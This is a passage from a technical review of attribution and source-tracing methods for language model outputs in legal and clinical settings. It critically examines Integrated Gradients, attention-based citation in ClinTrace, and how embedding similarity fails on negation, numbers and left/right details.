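It is less clear whether tokenizers explain most of the difference in performance. On the holdings task, LegalBERT beat BERT by 0.061 with the same tokenizer, and the best model beat BERT by only 0.067. Belew's BERT had an extra million training steps on Wikipedia to match LegalBERT's extra million on court decisions, so LegalBERT's advantage probably comes from the legal text. There were also 136 questions that only BERT answered correctly and another 118 that only LegalBERT did, and their shared tokenizer cannot explain these differences. Belew did not retrain a model with a different tokenizer, which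 would have tested the claim directly.

Belew names the zero baseline as a limitation and says finding a better one is an important remaining task. The study also did not remove the highest-scoring words to check whether the classifications changed, so it provides little evidence of faithfulness.

Two more recent legal studies also concern classifiers. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model that predicts court case outcomes. Integrated Gradients gave the text of clerks' notes an average score of 111, compared with 42 for structured case details and 19 for prior charges. Removing parts of the input also identified the notes as the most important part, which makes the result more convincing. However, the scores are for whole blocks of input, so they cannot show which words in a note mattered. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a different method, which scores segments of Indian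 court cases for a model that predicts appeal outcomes. The researchers compared the scores with the segments that human annotators had marked as important, which tests agreement with people rather than faithfulness.

### Five choices for a generated answer

Sundararajan and colleagues also tried their method on a translation system, which does generate text. The system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". They scored the English words separately for each piece of the German sentence, and "and" received most of the credit for "und". Only the English words could receive a score, although the German words already written also affect what comes next.

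Nguyen argues that anyone who attributes generated text makes five choices of this kind and should state them. Nguyen calls the five choices an Attribution Contract, a term unrelated to legal contracts.

Suppose a supply agreement reads "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice unless an order is outstanding." A model summarizes it as "Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, except while an order is open." A lawyer wants to know where the exception came from.

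| Choice | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number the attribution explains | The raw score, probability or log-probability of "except" |
| What is held fixed | Which parts of the input stay at full strength throughout | Possibly the ten words of the summary before "except" |
| Output | Which part of the answer the attribution explains | "Except", the whole exception or the whole summary |
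| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | Which parts of the input can receive a score | The agreement alone, or also the summary's earlier words |

If the lawyer makes everything before "except" eligible, the scores show what helped the model predict that word. The comma after "notice" might score highly, because a comma makes an exception more likely. If the lawyer holds the first ten words of the summary fixed and makes only the agreement eligible, the scores show which words of the agreement made "except" likely, given what the model had already written. "Unless" would probably score highest. To explain the whole exception, the lawyer would add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as re-scoring does.

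How a model generates text matters because some language models do not write from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so the lawyer could also ask in which round the model settled on an exception.

The agreement influenced the first ten words of the summary, and those words influenced "except". Scores computed with those ten words held fixed do not include this indirect influence.

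### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose the summary ends "except while an order is open or unpaid", although the termination clause doesn't mention payment. The lawyer computes scores for "unpaid" with all the earlier words eligible, and most of the credit goes to "order is open or". These scores don't establish that the model made up the condition while writing or that the agreement had nothing to do with it.

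Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The words just before "unpaid" score highly because they help to predict the next word, as they would in almost any sentence. The condition might still come from a payment clause elsewhere in the agreement. To find out, the lawyer should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the agreement. A condition that came from the summary's own earlier words suggests a problem with how the model generates text, while one that came from the agreement can be traced to a passage there.

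Nguyen used scores of this kind to find that the model's own words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the standing instructions 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially one that marks the start of the text and tends to absorb attribution although it carries no content. These percentages ignore plus and minus signs. Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline on each generated token's raw score, and every earlier token could receive attribution. The open model OLMoE-1B-7B answered 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions, always choosing the most likely next token and writing up to 16 tokens per answer.

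Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt's tokens:

| What changed | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model's earlier tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Raw score or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Raw score or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

Eligibility has a larger effect than it may seem, because holding the model's own tokens fixed also changes the path. Leaving them out of the results would keep the prompt's tokens in the same order. With a zero baseline for every token, the model's earlier tokens start at zero and scale up together with the prompt. When they are fixed, they are at full strength from the start, so the prompt's tokens act in a different context at every step.

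The last row is more surprising, since a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. At each point on the path, the two gradients differ only by a common factor, the probability itself, so they rank the tokens identically. But that factor changes along the path, so attribution of the probability gives more weight to steps where the word already has a high probability, while attribution of the log-probability gives more weight to earlier steps. The raw score differs from both because it ignores competing words. A phrase that raises the raw scores of "except" and "but" equally gets credit for the raw score of "except", even if it doesn't make "except" more likely relative to "but".

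A lawyer who runs the same software twice with a different setting could therefore see two or three of the top five words change. Neither list is necessarily wrong, but a report that includes either should state the settings used to produce it.

The percentages come from short factual answers. In a 300-token summary of a long agreement, the model's own words could receive a much larger or smaller share.

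### Scores that do not add up can still be useful

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check the software. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct value. Nguyen often found much larger errors on OLMoE. Over 60 questions, the median error was 56% of the actual change in the output at 20 steps, 121% at 50 steps and 47% at 200 steps.

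The cause is the design of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. As the input gains strength along the path, the model may switch from one set of networks to another, and the output jumps. If the output is 0 for the first half of the path and then jumps to 1, the gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the attributions add up to 0 instead of 1. When Nguyen made the model use the networks it had chosen for the real input along the whole path, the median error fell to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved broadly similarly. On Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model that makes its discrete choices before the attribution starts, the error generally shrank with more steps, to 13% at 2,048.

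Nguyen also ran the usual deletion test on the OLMoE scores, and the attribution ranking did better than random rankings for 91% of the output tokens. In an insertion test, which adds the tokens back in the same order, it did better for 78%. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

Completeness and perturbation tests can therefore disagree, and rejecting these scores because they failed the completeness test would have meant discarding a useful ranking. But random rankings are easy to beat, because in a contract they often start with words such as "the" and "of". A method could beat them and still rank "unless" below "notice".

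Scores can also add up perfectly and still be of little use. Belew cites a 2024 proof as showing that complete and linear methods cannot do better than guessing. Nguyen limits the result to some tasks, such as finding a feature that the model wrongly relies on.

### Attribution of generated legal text

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied gradient attribution to generated legal text. The closest is by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, who scored the words of a contract by their effect on a model's advice. Their method imitates a gradient without access to the model's internals:

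1. GPT-4 suggests a few synonyms for each word in the prompt, and the program swaps them in one at a time. A synonym is the closest thing in text to a very small change.
2. The model answers the original prompt and each altered prompt many times.
3. The program compares the embeddings of the two sets of answers, using the same kind of shuffling test that Rauba and colleagues developed for whole prompts.
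4. It averages the results over all the synonyms and over every place where the word occurs.

With three synonyms per word and 40 answers per prompt, the default in their code, the 84-word contract would need about 10,000 answers.

In the contract, one company pays another $10 million to develop AI software within 12 months. If the developer misses the deadline, it must refund half the money, unless the delay was beyond its reasonable control. "Agreement", "California" and "AI software" scored highly, while "product" and "governed" scored low. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model focused on the critical terms, and say this should give legal teams confidence in its output.

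The example does not support that much confidence. There was no known answer to compare the scores with, so the conclusion depends on the words looking right. Even that is debatable, since a "fully functional product" is what the developer has to deliver. "California" has no real synonym, and if GPT-4 suggested another state, the swap changed which law applies. The contract also uses "shall" twice, once to say that the penalties do not apply and once to require arbitration. The method averages the two into a single score.

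Synonyms are a particular problem in legal text. For a prompt about an executive accused of insider trading, the suggested replacements for "accused" included "charged" and "indicted". These words are close in everyday English, but an indictment is a formal step in a prosecution and an accusation need not be. If the model's advice changes after such a swap, the change may be a correct response to a different legal situation.

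Rauba and colleagues also compared seven models and found little agreement on which words mattered. The rank correlation was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and no pair exceeded 0.44. They conclude that the models are sensitive to different words, but random variation could also produce such low correlations. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. If that is typical, much of each ranking may be noise. Comparing rankings from two runs of the same model would show how much they vary by chance.

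Other work on generated legal text tests larger parts of the input. *NyayaRAG* (2025) describes a system that predicts judgments in Indian cases and explains them. The researchers removed whole components, such as the statutes or the precedents, and measured how much the predictions and explanations got worse. Leaving out precedents made the explanations less factual, clear and coherent. This shows that the precedents were useful, but it doesn't identify which words in them shaped a given explanation.

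Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the statute or precedent it names as the basis. They kept the facts of the case the same, replaced the named authority with an unrelated one, and read the model's developing verdict from its internal states. They concluded that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. The problem persisted in larger models and in one built for legal reasoning.

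## Tracing clinical summaries to their sources: ClinTrace

ClinTrace, published in 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Oracle Health AI, links each sentence of a clinical summary to sentences in the source document. It uses the attention weights that a model computes while it writes, whereas removal methods and gradient attribution need extra computation to explain an answer. ClinTrace also gives each summary sentence a groundedness score, and a low score means the source may not support the sentence.

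### From attention weights to citations

A language model generates each token by mixing information from the earlier tokens. An earlier token's attention weight is its share of the mixture, and the weights add up to 1. The model does this in successive layers, with many parallel units called heads, and each head has its own weights.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, turn these weights into citations in five steps:

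1. The program splits the source document into sentences and treats each one as a feature. An image counts as a single feature.
2. For each token of the summary, the program averages the attention weights over all layers and heads.
3. It adds up the averaged weights within each source sentence and assigns the token to the sentence with the highest total.
4. For each summary sentence, it cites every source sentence that received at least a set share of the tokens.
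5. It averages the highest totals from step 3 over the tokens of the summary sentence, or takes the largest of them. The result is the groundedness score.

With $\bar a_t(i)$ for the averaged weight that summary token $t$ gives to source token $i$, $S_j$ for source sentence $j$ and $T$ for the tokens of a summary sentence, the averaged version of the score is

$$c_t=\max_j\sum_{i\in S_j}\bar a_t(i),\qquad \phi=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}c_t$$

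One radiology report in the paper describes fluid around both lungs, which had decreased on the right and was unchanged on the left. The model summarized this as "stable or decreased". Suppose the summary sentence has ten tokens, and the program assigns five to the sentence about the right lung, four to the one about the left lung and one to a sentence about the heart. With a threshold of 20%, the program would cite the two lung sentences but not the heart sentence, which has only 10% of the tokens.

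The groundedness scores in the paper's examples are small, from 0.015 to 0.035. If a source report has six sentences and a summary sentence scores 0.02, the whole report received at most 12% of the attention on average. The rest went to the instructions, formatting tokens and the summary's earlier words.

### How well the citations matched

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on two tasks. In the first, a model read the findings sections of 1,603 chest X-ray reports and wrote the short "impression" that normally follows each one. In the second, a model summarized 1,662 online consultations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included a photograph. The models were Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which its developers trained further on medical images and text.

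The main measure was F1, which combines the share of cited sentences that are correct ($P$) with the share of correct sentences that the program cited ($R$):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives F1 in percent. One baseline prompted the model to name its own sources, and two others chose source sentences by embedding similarity.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, radiology | Qwen3-8B, dialogue | HuatuoGPT, radiology | HuatuoGPT, dialogue |
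|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Model names its sources | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| Embeddings from the model's own encoder | 34.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Embeddings from CLIP | 31.7 | 37.4 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Random | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

The 92% and 88% in the paper's abstract are the results for Qwen3-8B alone. The claim in its introduction of over 90% on both tasks is true only of HuatuoGPT. On the dialogues, the cited set exactly matched the reference set for only about 60% of summary sentences with either model, and the rest had at least one missing or extra source. ClinTrace's F1 for whether to cite the photograph was 82% with Qwen3-8B and 81% with HuatuoGPT.

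The baselines are surprisingly weak. Both embedding baselines were only slightly better than chance, yet a good embedding model should easily match pairs like "Right PICC line ends at low SVC" (a catheter ending in a large vein near the heart) in one source and "Right PICC line terminates in low SVC" in its summary. CLIP was a poor choice because its developers built it to match pictures with captions. Yan and colleagues used a proper sentence-embedding model only in a later test.

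The self-citation baseline's result may also be due more to the small models than to self-citation itself. *Verifiable by Construction* tested fourteen models on questions about clinical guidelines, and eleven of them supplied a word-for-word quote for over 90% of their claims. The quotes fully supported between 33% and 78% of those eleven models' claims, so self-citation was flawed but far from random.

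### The labels measure support

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the reference labels. Given the numbered source sentences and one summary sentence, it listed the source sentences from which the summary sentence drew "content or meaning". It judged only from the text, without access to the inner workings of the model that wrote the summary. The F1 figures therefore measure how well ClinTrace finds supporting sentences, not whether those sentences influenced the summarizing model.

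The judge was also told to list any source sentence that the summary "directly references", so a summary that changed the meaning, such as from "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax", could count as correctly cited. Yan and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand and found agreement in line with earlier studies, but they warn that such a judge may be biased on sentences with negation. They also describe their attribution as correlational, not causal.

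### Is attention evidence of influence?

A direct test of influence is to hide the cited text and re-score the answer. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *OmniTrace* on a closely related method, which averages attention over the last third of the layers. The models answered 400 questions, each with 15 quotes from a long document, some text and some images. The researchers blanked out the two highest-scoring quotes and measured how much the average log-probability of the answer's tokens fell. The table shows how much larger this fall was than the fall from blanking out two random quotes.

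| How the two quotes were chosen | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, heads weighted equally | 0.351 | 0.105 |
| Attention, trained head weights | 0.374 | 0.432 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.216 | 0.248 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.368 | 0.451 |

For Qwen2.5-Omni, attention did almost as well as leave-one-out, which needs 16 extra runs per question. For MiniCPM-o, attention had less than a quarter of leave-one-out's effect and did worse than embedding similarity. ClinTrace also weights all heads equally, and its paper reports no removal test, so either model's results could be the better guide to its faithfulness.

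Weighting all attention heads equally can fail because heads have different functions. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One head put most of its weight on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while others gave high weight to seemingly irrelevant words. The average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

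AT2 learns how much to rely on each attention head. The researchers removed random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and fitted the head weights that best predicted the effects. On new texts, AT2 then did about as well as methods that run many removals each time, and took less than half the time of a single model run. This is the best evidence in favour of attention, since it shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict influence. But the head weights have to be fitted separately for each model.

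Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, which found that attention weights agreed poorly with gradients and that changing the weights often barely changed the output. Attention weights can also point to the wrong words, because after the first layer each position already contains information from earlier positions. A high weight on "pneumothorax" may reflect the "no" before it, or something from another sentence. Averaged attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't show that a source sentence made a statement less likely.

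ClinTrace adds up the weights within each sentence, which also favours long sentences. In the *OmniTrace* tests, the attention scores of quotes had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their length, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out scores. Dividing the attention scores by length overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.60.

### Groundedness and abstention

ClinTrace also uses attention to find statements that the source doesn't support. Yan and colleagues assume that attention is concentrated on a specific source sentence when a statement has a basis in the source, and spread out when it doesn't. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.6 label 3,369 summary sentences from Qwen3-8B and 3,000 from HuatuoGPT as supported, partially supported or unsupported. About 38% of each model's sentences were not fully supported.

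The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not fully supported. Random scoring would give 0.5. Groundedness reached 0.77 for HuatuoGPT but only 0.59 for Qwen3-8B. A simple alternative, the highest embedding similarity between the summary sentence and any source sentence, reached 0.76 and 0.70, respectively. It needs a second model, but a very small one, and it also works with closed models.

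Even the 0.59 is a favourable figure, because Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token scores and reported the best one for each model, choosing it on the same data. Averaging the scores, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, gave 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, barely better than chance.

ClinTrace attributes the difference between the models to medical training, which it suggests makes attention more structured. This is possible, but HuatuoGPT and Qwen3-8B differ in more than medical training, because HuatuoGPT is built on an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL. Comparing HuatuoGPT with Qwen2.5-VL would be a better test. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o also show that equally weighted attention can work much better on one general-purpose model than on another.

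Yan and colleagues then tried abstention, which means withholding the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to review. They call the share of supported sentences "faithfulness", which here describes the summary rather than the attribution scores. Withholding 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised this share among the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%, and withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the share started at 62.2% and rose to only about 65% at best over most of the range of withholding rates.

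HuatuoGPT's results look different when converted into numbers of sentences:

| | Supported | Not fully supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 108 | 492 | 600 |
| Shown | 1,742 | 658 | 2,400 |
| All | 1,850 | 1,150 | 3,000 |

Most of the withheld sentences did have a problem, so they would be worth a clinician's time. Of the sentences shown, 72.6% had no problem, which is a good result because a perfect score would have raised that share only to 77.1%. But more than half of the problem sentences were still among those shown, where they made up over a quarter of the text. A clinician who trusted everything that ClinTrace had not flagged would miss them.

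The examples raise doubts about what the score measures. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote in a summary that a patient's skin condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the dialogue had mentioned. That sentence correctly received the lowest score in the summary, but it was also the last sentence, and in all four examples the scores fall almost steadily from first sentence to last. As the summary grows, attention is spread over more tokens, so some of the fall would probably occur even if every sentence were accurate. Comparing ClinTrace with a rule that always flags the last sentence would show how much of its success depends on position.

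In both radiology examples, the heading "IMPRESSION:" got one of the highest scores (0.034 and 0.035), although it contains no clinical information. Yan and colleagues say this is because the model attends to the instruction in the prompt, but their formula counts only attention to the source. The heading came first, so its position may explain the scores better. In the summary of the fluid around the lungs, the misleading "stable or decreased" scored 0.022, the same as an accurate sentence about the heart, so no threshold could separate the two.

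Other research contradicts the assumption that concentrated attention is a good sign. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had a second model read finished answers together with their sources. They report that attention spreads broadly over the source when an answer is faithful and often collapses onto a few tokens when it is not. Using labelled examples to weight the heads raised the AUROC by 0.43 to 0.52 over a plain average of the heads, so the plain average cannot have exceeded 0.57 on any of their seven models.

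Acharya, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, studied answers to questions about medical images. In false answers, attention tended to be more concentrated on the words of the question and more diffuse over the image. A detector that treated text and image separately had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89, compared with 0.54 to 0.72 for one that did not. Neither study tested clinical summaries, but together they suggest that what concentrated attention indicates depends on the model, the attention head and the type of input.

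Even a reliable groundedness score could miss a reversed finding. If the source says "no pneumothorax" and the summary reports a pneumothorax, the model probably drew on that source sentence, so the error could receive the right citation and a high score. More generally, 37% of HuatuoGPT's correctly cited sentences were not fully supported. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a clinical summarizer that adds an entailment check to its attention score, which could catch such errors.

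### LCDS: choosing sources by text similarity

*LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes discharge summaries, the documents a hospital produces when a patient leaves. Before the model writes anything, the system uses text similarity to select which parts of the patient's record the model should read.

The researchers collected 500 records from 15 hospital departments, each with a physician's summary. For the longer sections, they split the summary by topic and compared each piece with every field of the record. A field counted as a source if its similarity to the piece was above 0.8. For example, if details of chemotherapy came from one field for two patients and from another field for one patient, the fields got priorities of 2/3 and 1/3. For a new patient, the program takes the text from the field with the highest priority and moves to the next if that field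 is missing.

The similarity measure is BM25, a search-engine formula related to TF-IDF. In its usual form, the score of text $d$ for query $q$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d)+k\,(1-b+b\,|d|/L)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ is the length of $d$, $L$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is a rarity weight like the one in TF-IDF. If a text has average length and contains each shared word once, the fraction equals 1 for each of those words, so the score is the sum of their IDF weights. BM25, like TF-IDF, only matches words, although Yuan and colleagues call this semantic similarity.

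Suppose a physician's summary says "The wound shows no signs of infection." A note from day 3 says "The wound shows signs of infection," and a note from day 8 says "Incision clean and dry, without redness or discharge." The day 3 note contains every word of the summary except "no", which is so common in medical records that BM25 gives it a weight close to zero. The day 8 note shares no words with the summary and scores 0. BM25 links the statement to the note that contradicts it and misses the one that supports it. Embeddings would score the day 8 note as related, but they also tend to score a finding and its negation as similar, so the day 3 note could still rank first.

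In LCDS, one such mismatch would have little effect, because the priorities combine data from many patients. If the same mismatch were common, the program could give the model early notes instead of later ones, and a summary might report an infection that had already cleared.

LCDS uses GPT-4o rather than BM25 to make the links it shows to reviewers. GPT-4o receives each summary sentence with the numbered sentences of the record and returns the numbers of those that support it. GPT-4o can take a "no" into account, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often its links were right. They had medical experts rate the quality of the summaries, which scored 31 out of 100 for GPT-4o alone, 53 for GPT-4o within LCDS and 79 for a smaller model trained on medical records within LCDS. When the smaller model writes the summary, GPT-4o's links can show only which record sentences support it, not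 which ones the smaller model used, because GPT-4o played no part in the writing. A physician who clicks on a summary sentence sees the linked text highlighted in the record. If the link is to the day 3 note, the physician has to notice that the "no" is missing.

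## When "no evidence of tumour" scores like "evidence of tumour"

llmSHAP and ConceptX use embedding similarity as their value function, and MExGen offers it as an option. These methods only work if embeddings can tell a changed finding from a reworded one. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, give a small table of medical phrases on which embeddings often can't. They were testing how well 15 language models extract facts from pathology and radiology reports, and needed a way to grade free-text answers such as the name of a disease. They tried three embedding models on 16 pairs of phrases: all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM for short), which llmSHAP also uses; all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet), a larger general-purpose model; and embeddinggemma-300m-medical, which specializes in medical text. Seven of the pairs are enough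 to show the problem:

| Pair | Meaning | MiniLM | mpnet | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | Opposite | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| No history of diabetes / History of diabetes | Opposite | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Stage II cancer / Stage 2 cancer | Same | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Leukaemia / Leukemia | Same | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | Same | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
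| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | Same | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | Different | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Suppose a program treats two answers as equivalent when their similarity is above a threshold. On the medical model, no threshold could both accept the two ways of writing "stage 2", which requires a value below 0.92, and reject the tumour reversal, which requires at least 0.96. On MiniLM and mpnet, a threshold of 0.9 would separate these two pairs, but it would also reject "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Any threshold low enough to accept that pair would also accept the tumour reversal.

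llmSHAP and ConceptX use the similarity itself rather than a threshold, but they have the same problem. Rescaling the similarities doesn't help either, because any formula that keeps them in the same order still puts the reversal above the paraphrase.

Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model for their study because it recognized abbreviations and translations that the other two did not. But it gives fairly high scores to almost everything. The lowest of its 16 scores is 0.67, and it rates "bladder" and "head-and-neck" as more alike than "renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation. They themselves warn about the tumour pair, and recommend recording such findings as fixed categories, with rules to handle negation and uncertainty.

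The problem is older than these models. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021, first published in a journal in 2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues trained earlier kinds of embedding model on 1.7 million biomedical articles. On 100 sentence pairs, their best single model had a correlation of 0.82 with experts' similarity ratings. They then tested 13 pairs in which one sentence negated the other and seven in which an antonym reversed the meaning. The best model gave the negation pairs an average similarity of 0.93 and the antonym pairs 0.97, compared with 0.65 for 11 pairs that the experts had rated as highly similar. The other five models also scored the contradictions higher, though sometimes only slightly. The samples were too small for a significance test.

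### Why a reversal stays close

Sixteen hand-picked phrases cannot show how often embeddings fail in this way. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a larger test on everyday English, using a public set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example by turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether the embeddings placed the first sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

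The negation was closer than the partner in about 23% of cases when people had rated the partner between 0.8 and 1, and in about 52% when they had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8. In these embeddings, a negated sentence is therefore about as close to the original as a sentence that people call roughly equivalent.

Cao explains that this kind of similarity is mainly about topic. On the rating scale, 0 means that two texts are about different topics, and 0.6 means that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. The scale has no separate level for negation. "Evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" are about the same topic, so a model that matches such ratings well can still score them as similar. This is often useful in a search engine, since a doctor looking for reports about tumours may also want those that rule one out. Blagec and colleagues point out that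 training on context adds to the problem, because antonyms tend to appear near the same words.

Embeddings do register the word "no", but cosine similarity makes its effect look small. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the distance between them is

$$\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(a,b))}$$

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, so adding "no" moves the vector by more than a quarter of its length. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model that matches images with text. Adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in roughly the same direction for different objects. By the formula above, this shift still leaves a cosine of about 0.95. The shift followed the negation direction most closely for "not a" and least for "no", the most common form in clinical notes.

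### Giving more weight to negation

If the information is already in the embedding, a different way of comparing embeddings might bring it out. Cao does this without retraining the model. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding, and some of these terms separate paraphrases from negations better than others. For a sentence $t$, its paraphrase $p$ and its negation $n$, the contribution of position $k$ is

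$$v_k=\frac{t_k\,p_k}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}-\frac{t_k\,n_k}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert n\rVert}$$

Cao averages $v_k$ over many examples, divides each average by the largest to get $\bar v_k$, and gives position $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{a\bar v_k}$. A larger $a$ shifts more weight to the positions that detect negation.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. In the first test, the embeddings had to pick a paraphrase over a simple negation, so guessing would score 50%. The other tests had three candidates that mixed negations with antonyms, so guessing would score 33%.

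| Test | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | Eight general-purpose models | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| Mixed, with weights from simple negation | The same eight | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| Mixed, with weights from 200 mixed examples | The same eight | 59.2 | 73.7 |
| Mixed, with weights from 200 mixed examples | mpnet | 32.1 | 45.2 |
| Mixed, with weights from 200 mixed examples | Three models built on large language models | 65.1 | 77.0 |

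The method needs few examples, and 200 worked nearly as well as 1,000. It also did little harm to ordinary comparisons, lowering the correlation with human ratings by only about one percentage point. But weights learned from simple negation barely helped with the mixed sentences, so a hospital would probably need examples from its own kind of text. Even after the repair, the eight models chose wrongly about a quarter of the time, and mpnet did so more than half the time.

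Cao intends the weights only for tasks that depend on negation. An attribution program can't predict which deletion will reverse an answer, so it would have to use the weights for every comparison. That seems acceptable because the drawback is small.

Another approach is to retrain the embedding model on examples of negation and hedging written by a large language model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that this significantly improved results on negation tests and left general performance about the same.

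### Numbers, units and doses

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 embedding models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. In both of the models it examined most closely, one of which was mpnet, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" share a decimal point and a 5. The models were also unreliable on unit conversions, where different words describe the same quantity (one metre is 100 centimetres, for example).

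Opitz and Michail also checked how often the models ranked pairs of measurements correctly by distance. The models averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. mpnet reached 72% and MiniLM 70%. The lowest score, 63%, went to embeddinggemma-300m, the general-purpose counterpart of the medical model in the tumour example. They did not test the medical version, which could behave differently.

Reweighting helps less with numbers than with negation. Opitz and Michail trained a regression to give more weight to the useful parts of each embedding. On measurements it had not seen, the average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. This suggests that the embeddings hold little information about quantity that a simple reweighting can recover.

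In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in 13 models, using artificial financial sentences in which, for example, a market share grew by 2% or by 20%. Neither study tested drug doses. Embeddings may well treat "5 mg" and "50 mg" as nearly the same, since they differ by a single character, but we don't know how large the effect is on prescriptions. The table of medical phrases doesn't show this, because "Stage II" and "Stage 2" are the same number in two notations.

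### Left, right and "possible"

A radiology report that puts a nodule in the wrong lung is dangerous even if every other word is right. In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how well embeddings handle such details. They were building a radiology embedding model at Qure.ai, a medical imaging company, starting from the general-purpose model Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Early tests checked whether the general-purpose model placed a description closer to a compatible one than to one with a different size or side. It did so 52% of the time for size and 66% for side, where guessing would score 50%.

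After training on millions of radiology examples, the new model averaged 99.6% across ten attributes on artificial descriptions, but it did much worse on complete reports. The researchers changed the side of one finding and compared the edited report with a paraphrase of the original. The edited report should have scored lower than the paraphrase, but did in only 9.7% of comparisons for X-rays and 7.4% for CT scans. Paraphrasing rewords the whole report, so it moves the embedding much further than swapping "left" for "right", which changes only one word.

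Comparing the reports sentence by sentence raised these figures to 45% and 63%. GREEN, a language model that reads both reports and lists the clinical errors, reached 81% and 78%. It took about 46 minutes per 1,000 pairs, compared with nine seconds for the embeddings, so it would be slow for an attribution program that makes a thousand comparisons for one patient.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of the same dilution in a single long sentence about a grant programme. Adding "very well" to "may be available" lowered the similarity to 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave a similarity of 0.98.

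Embeddings also capture hedges poorly. Prabhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from an embedding whether a report described a finding as present, absent or uncertain. For uncertain findings, the F1 score was 0.37 with the original model and 0.45 with the radiology model, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for whether a finding was present. Another program produced the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Still, an attribution program that uses such embeddings could easily miss a change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

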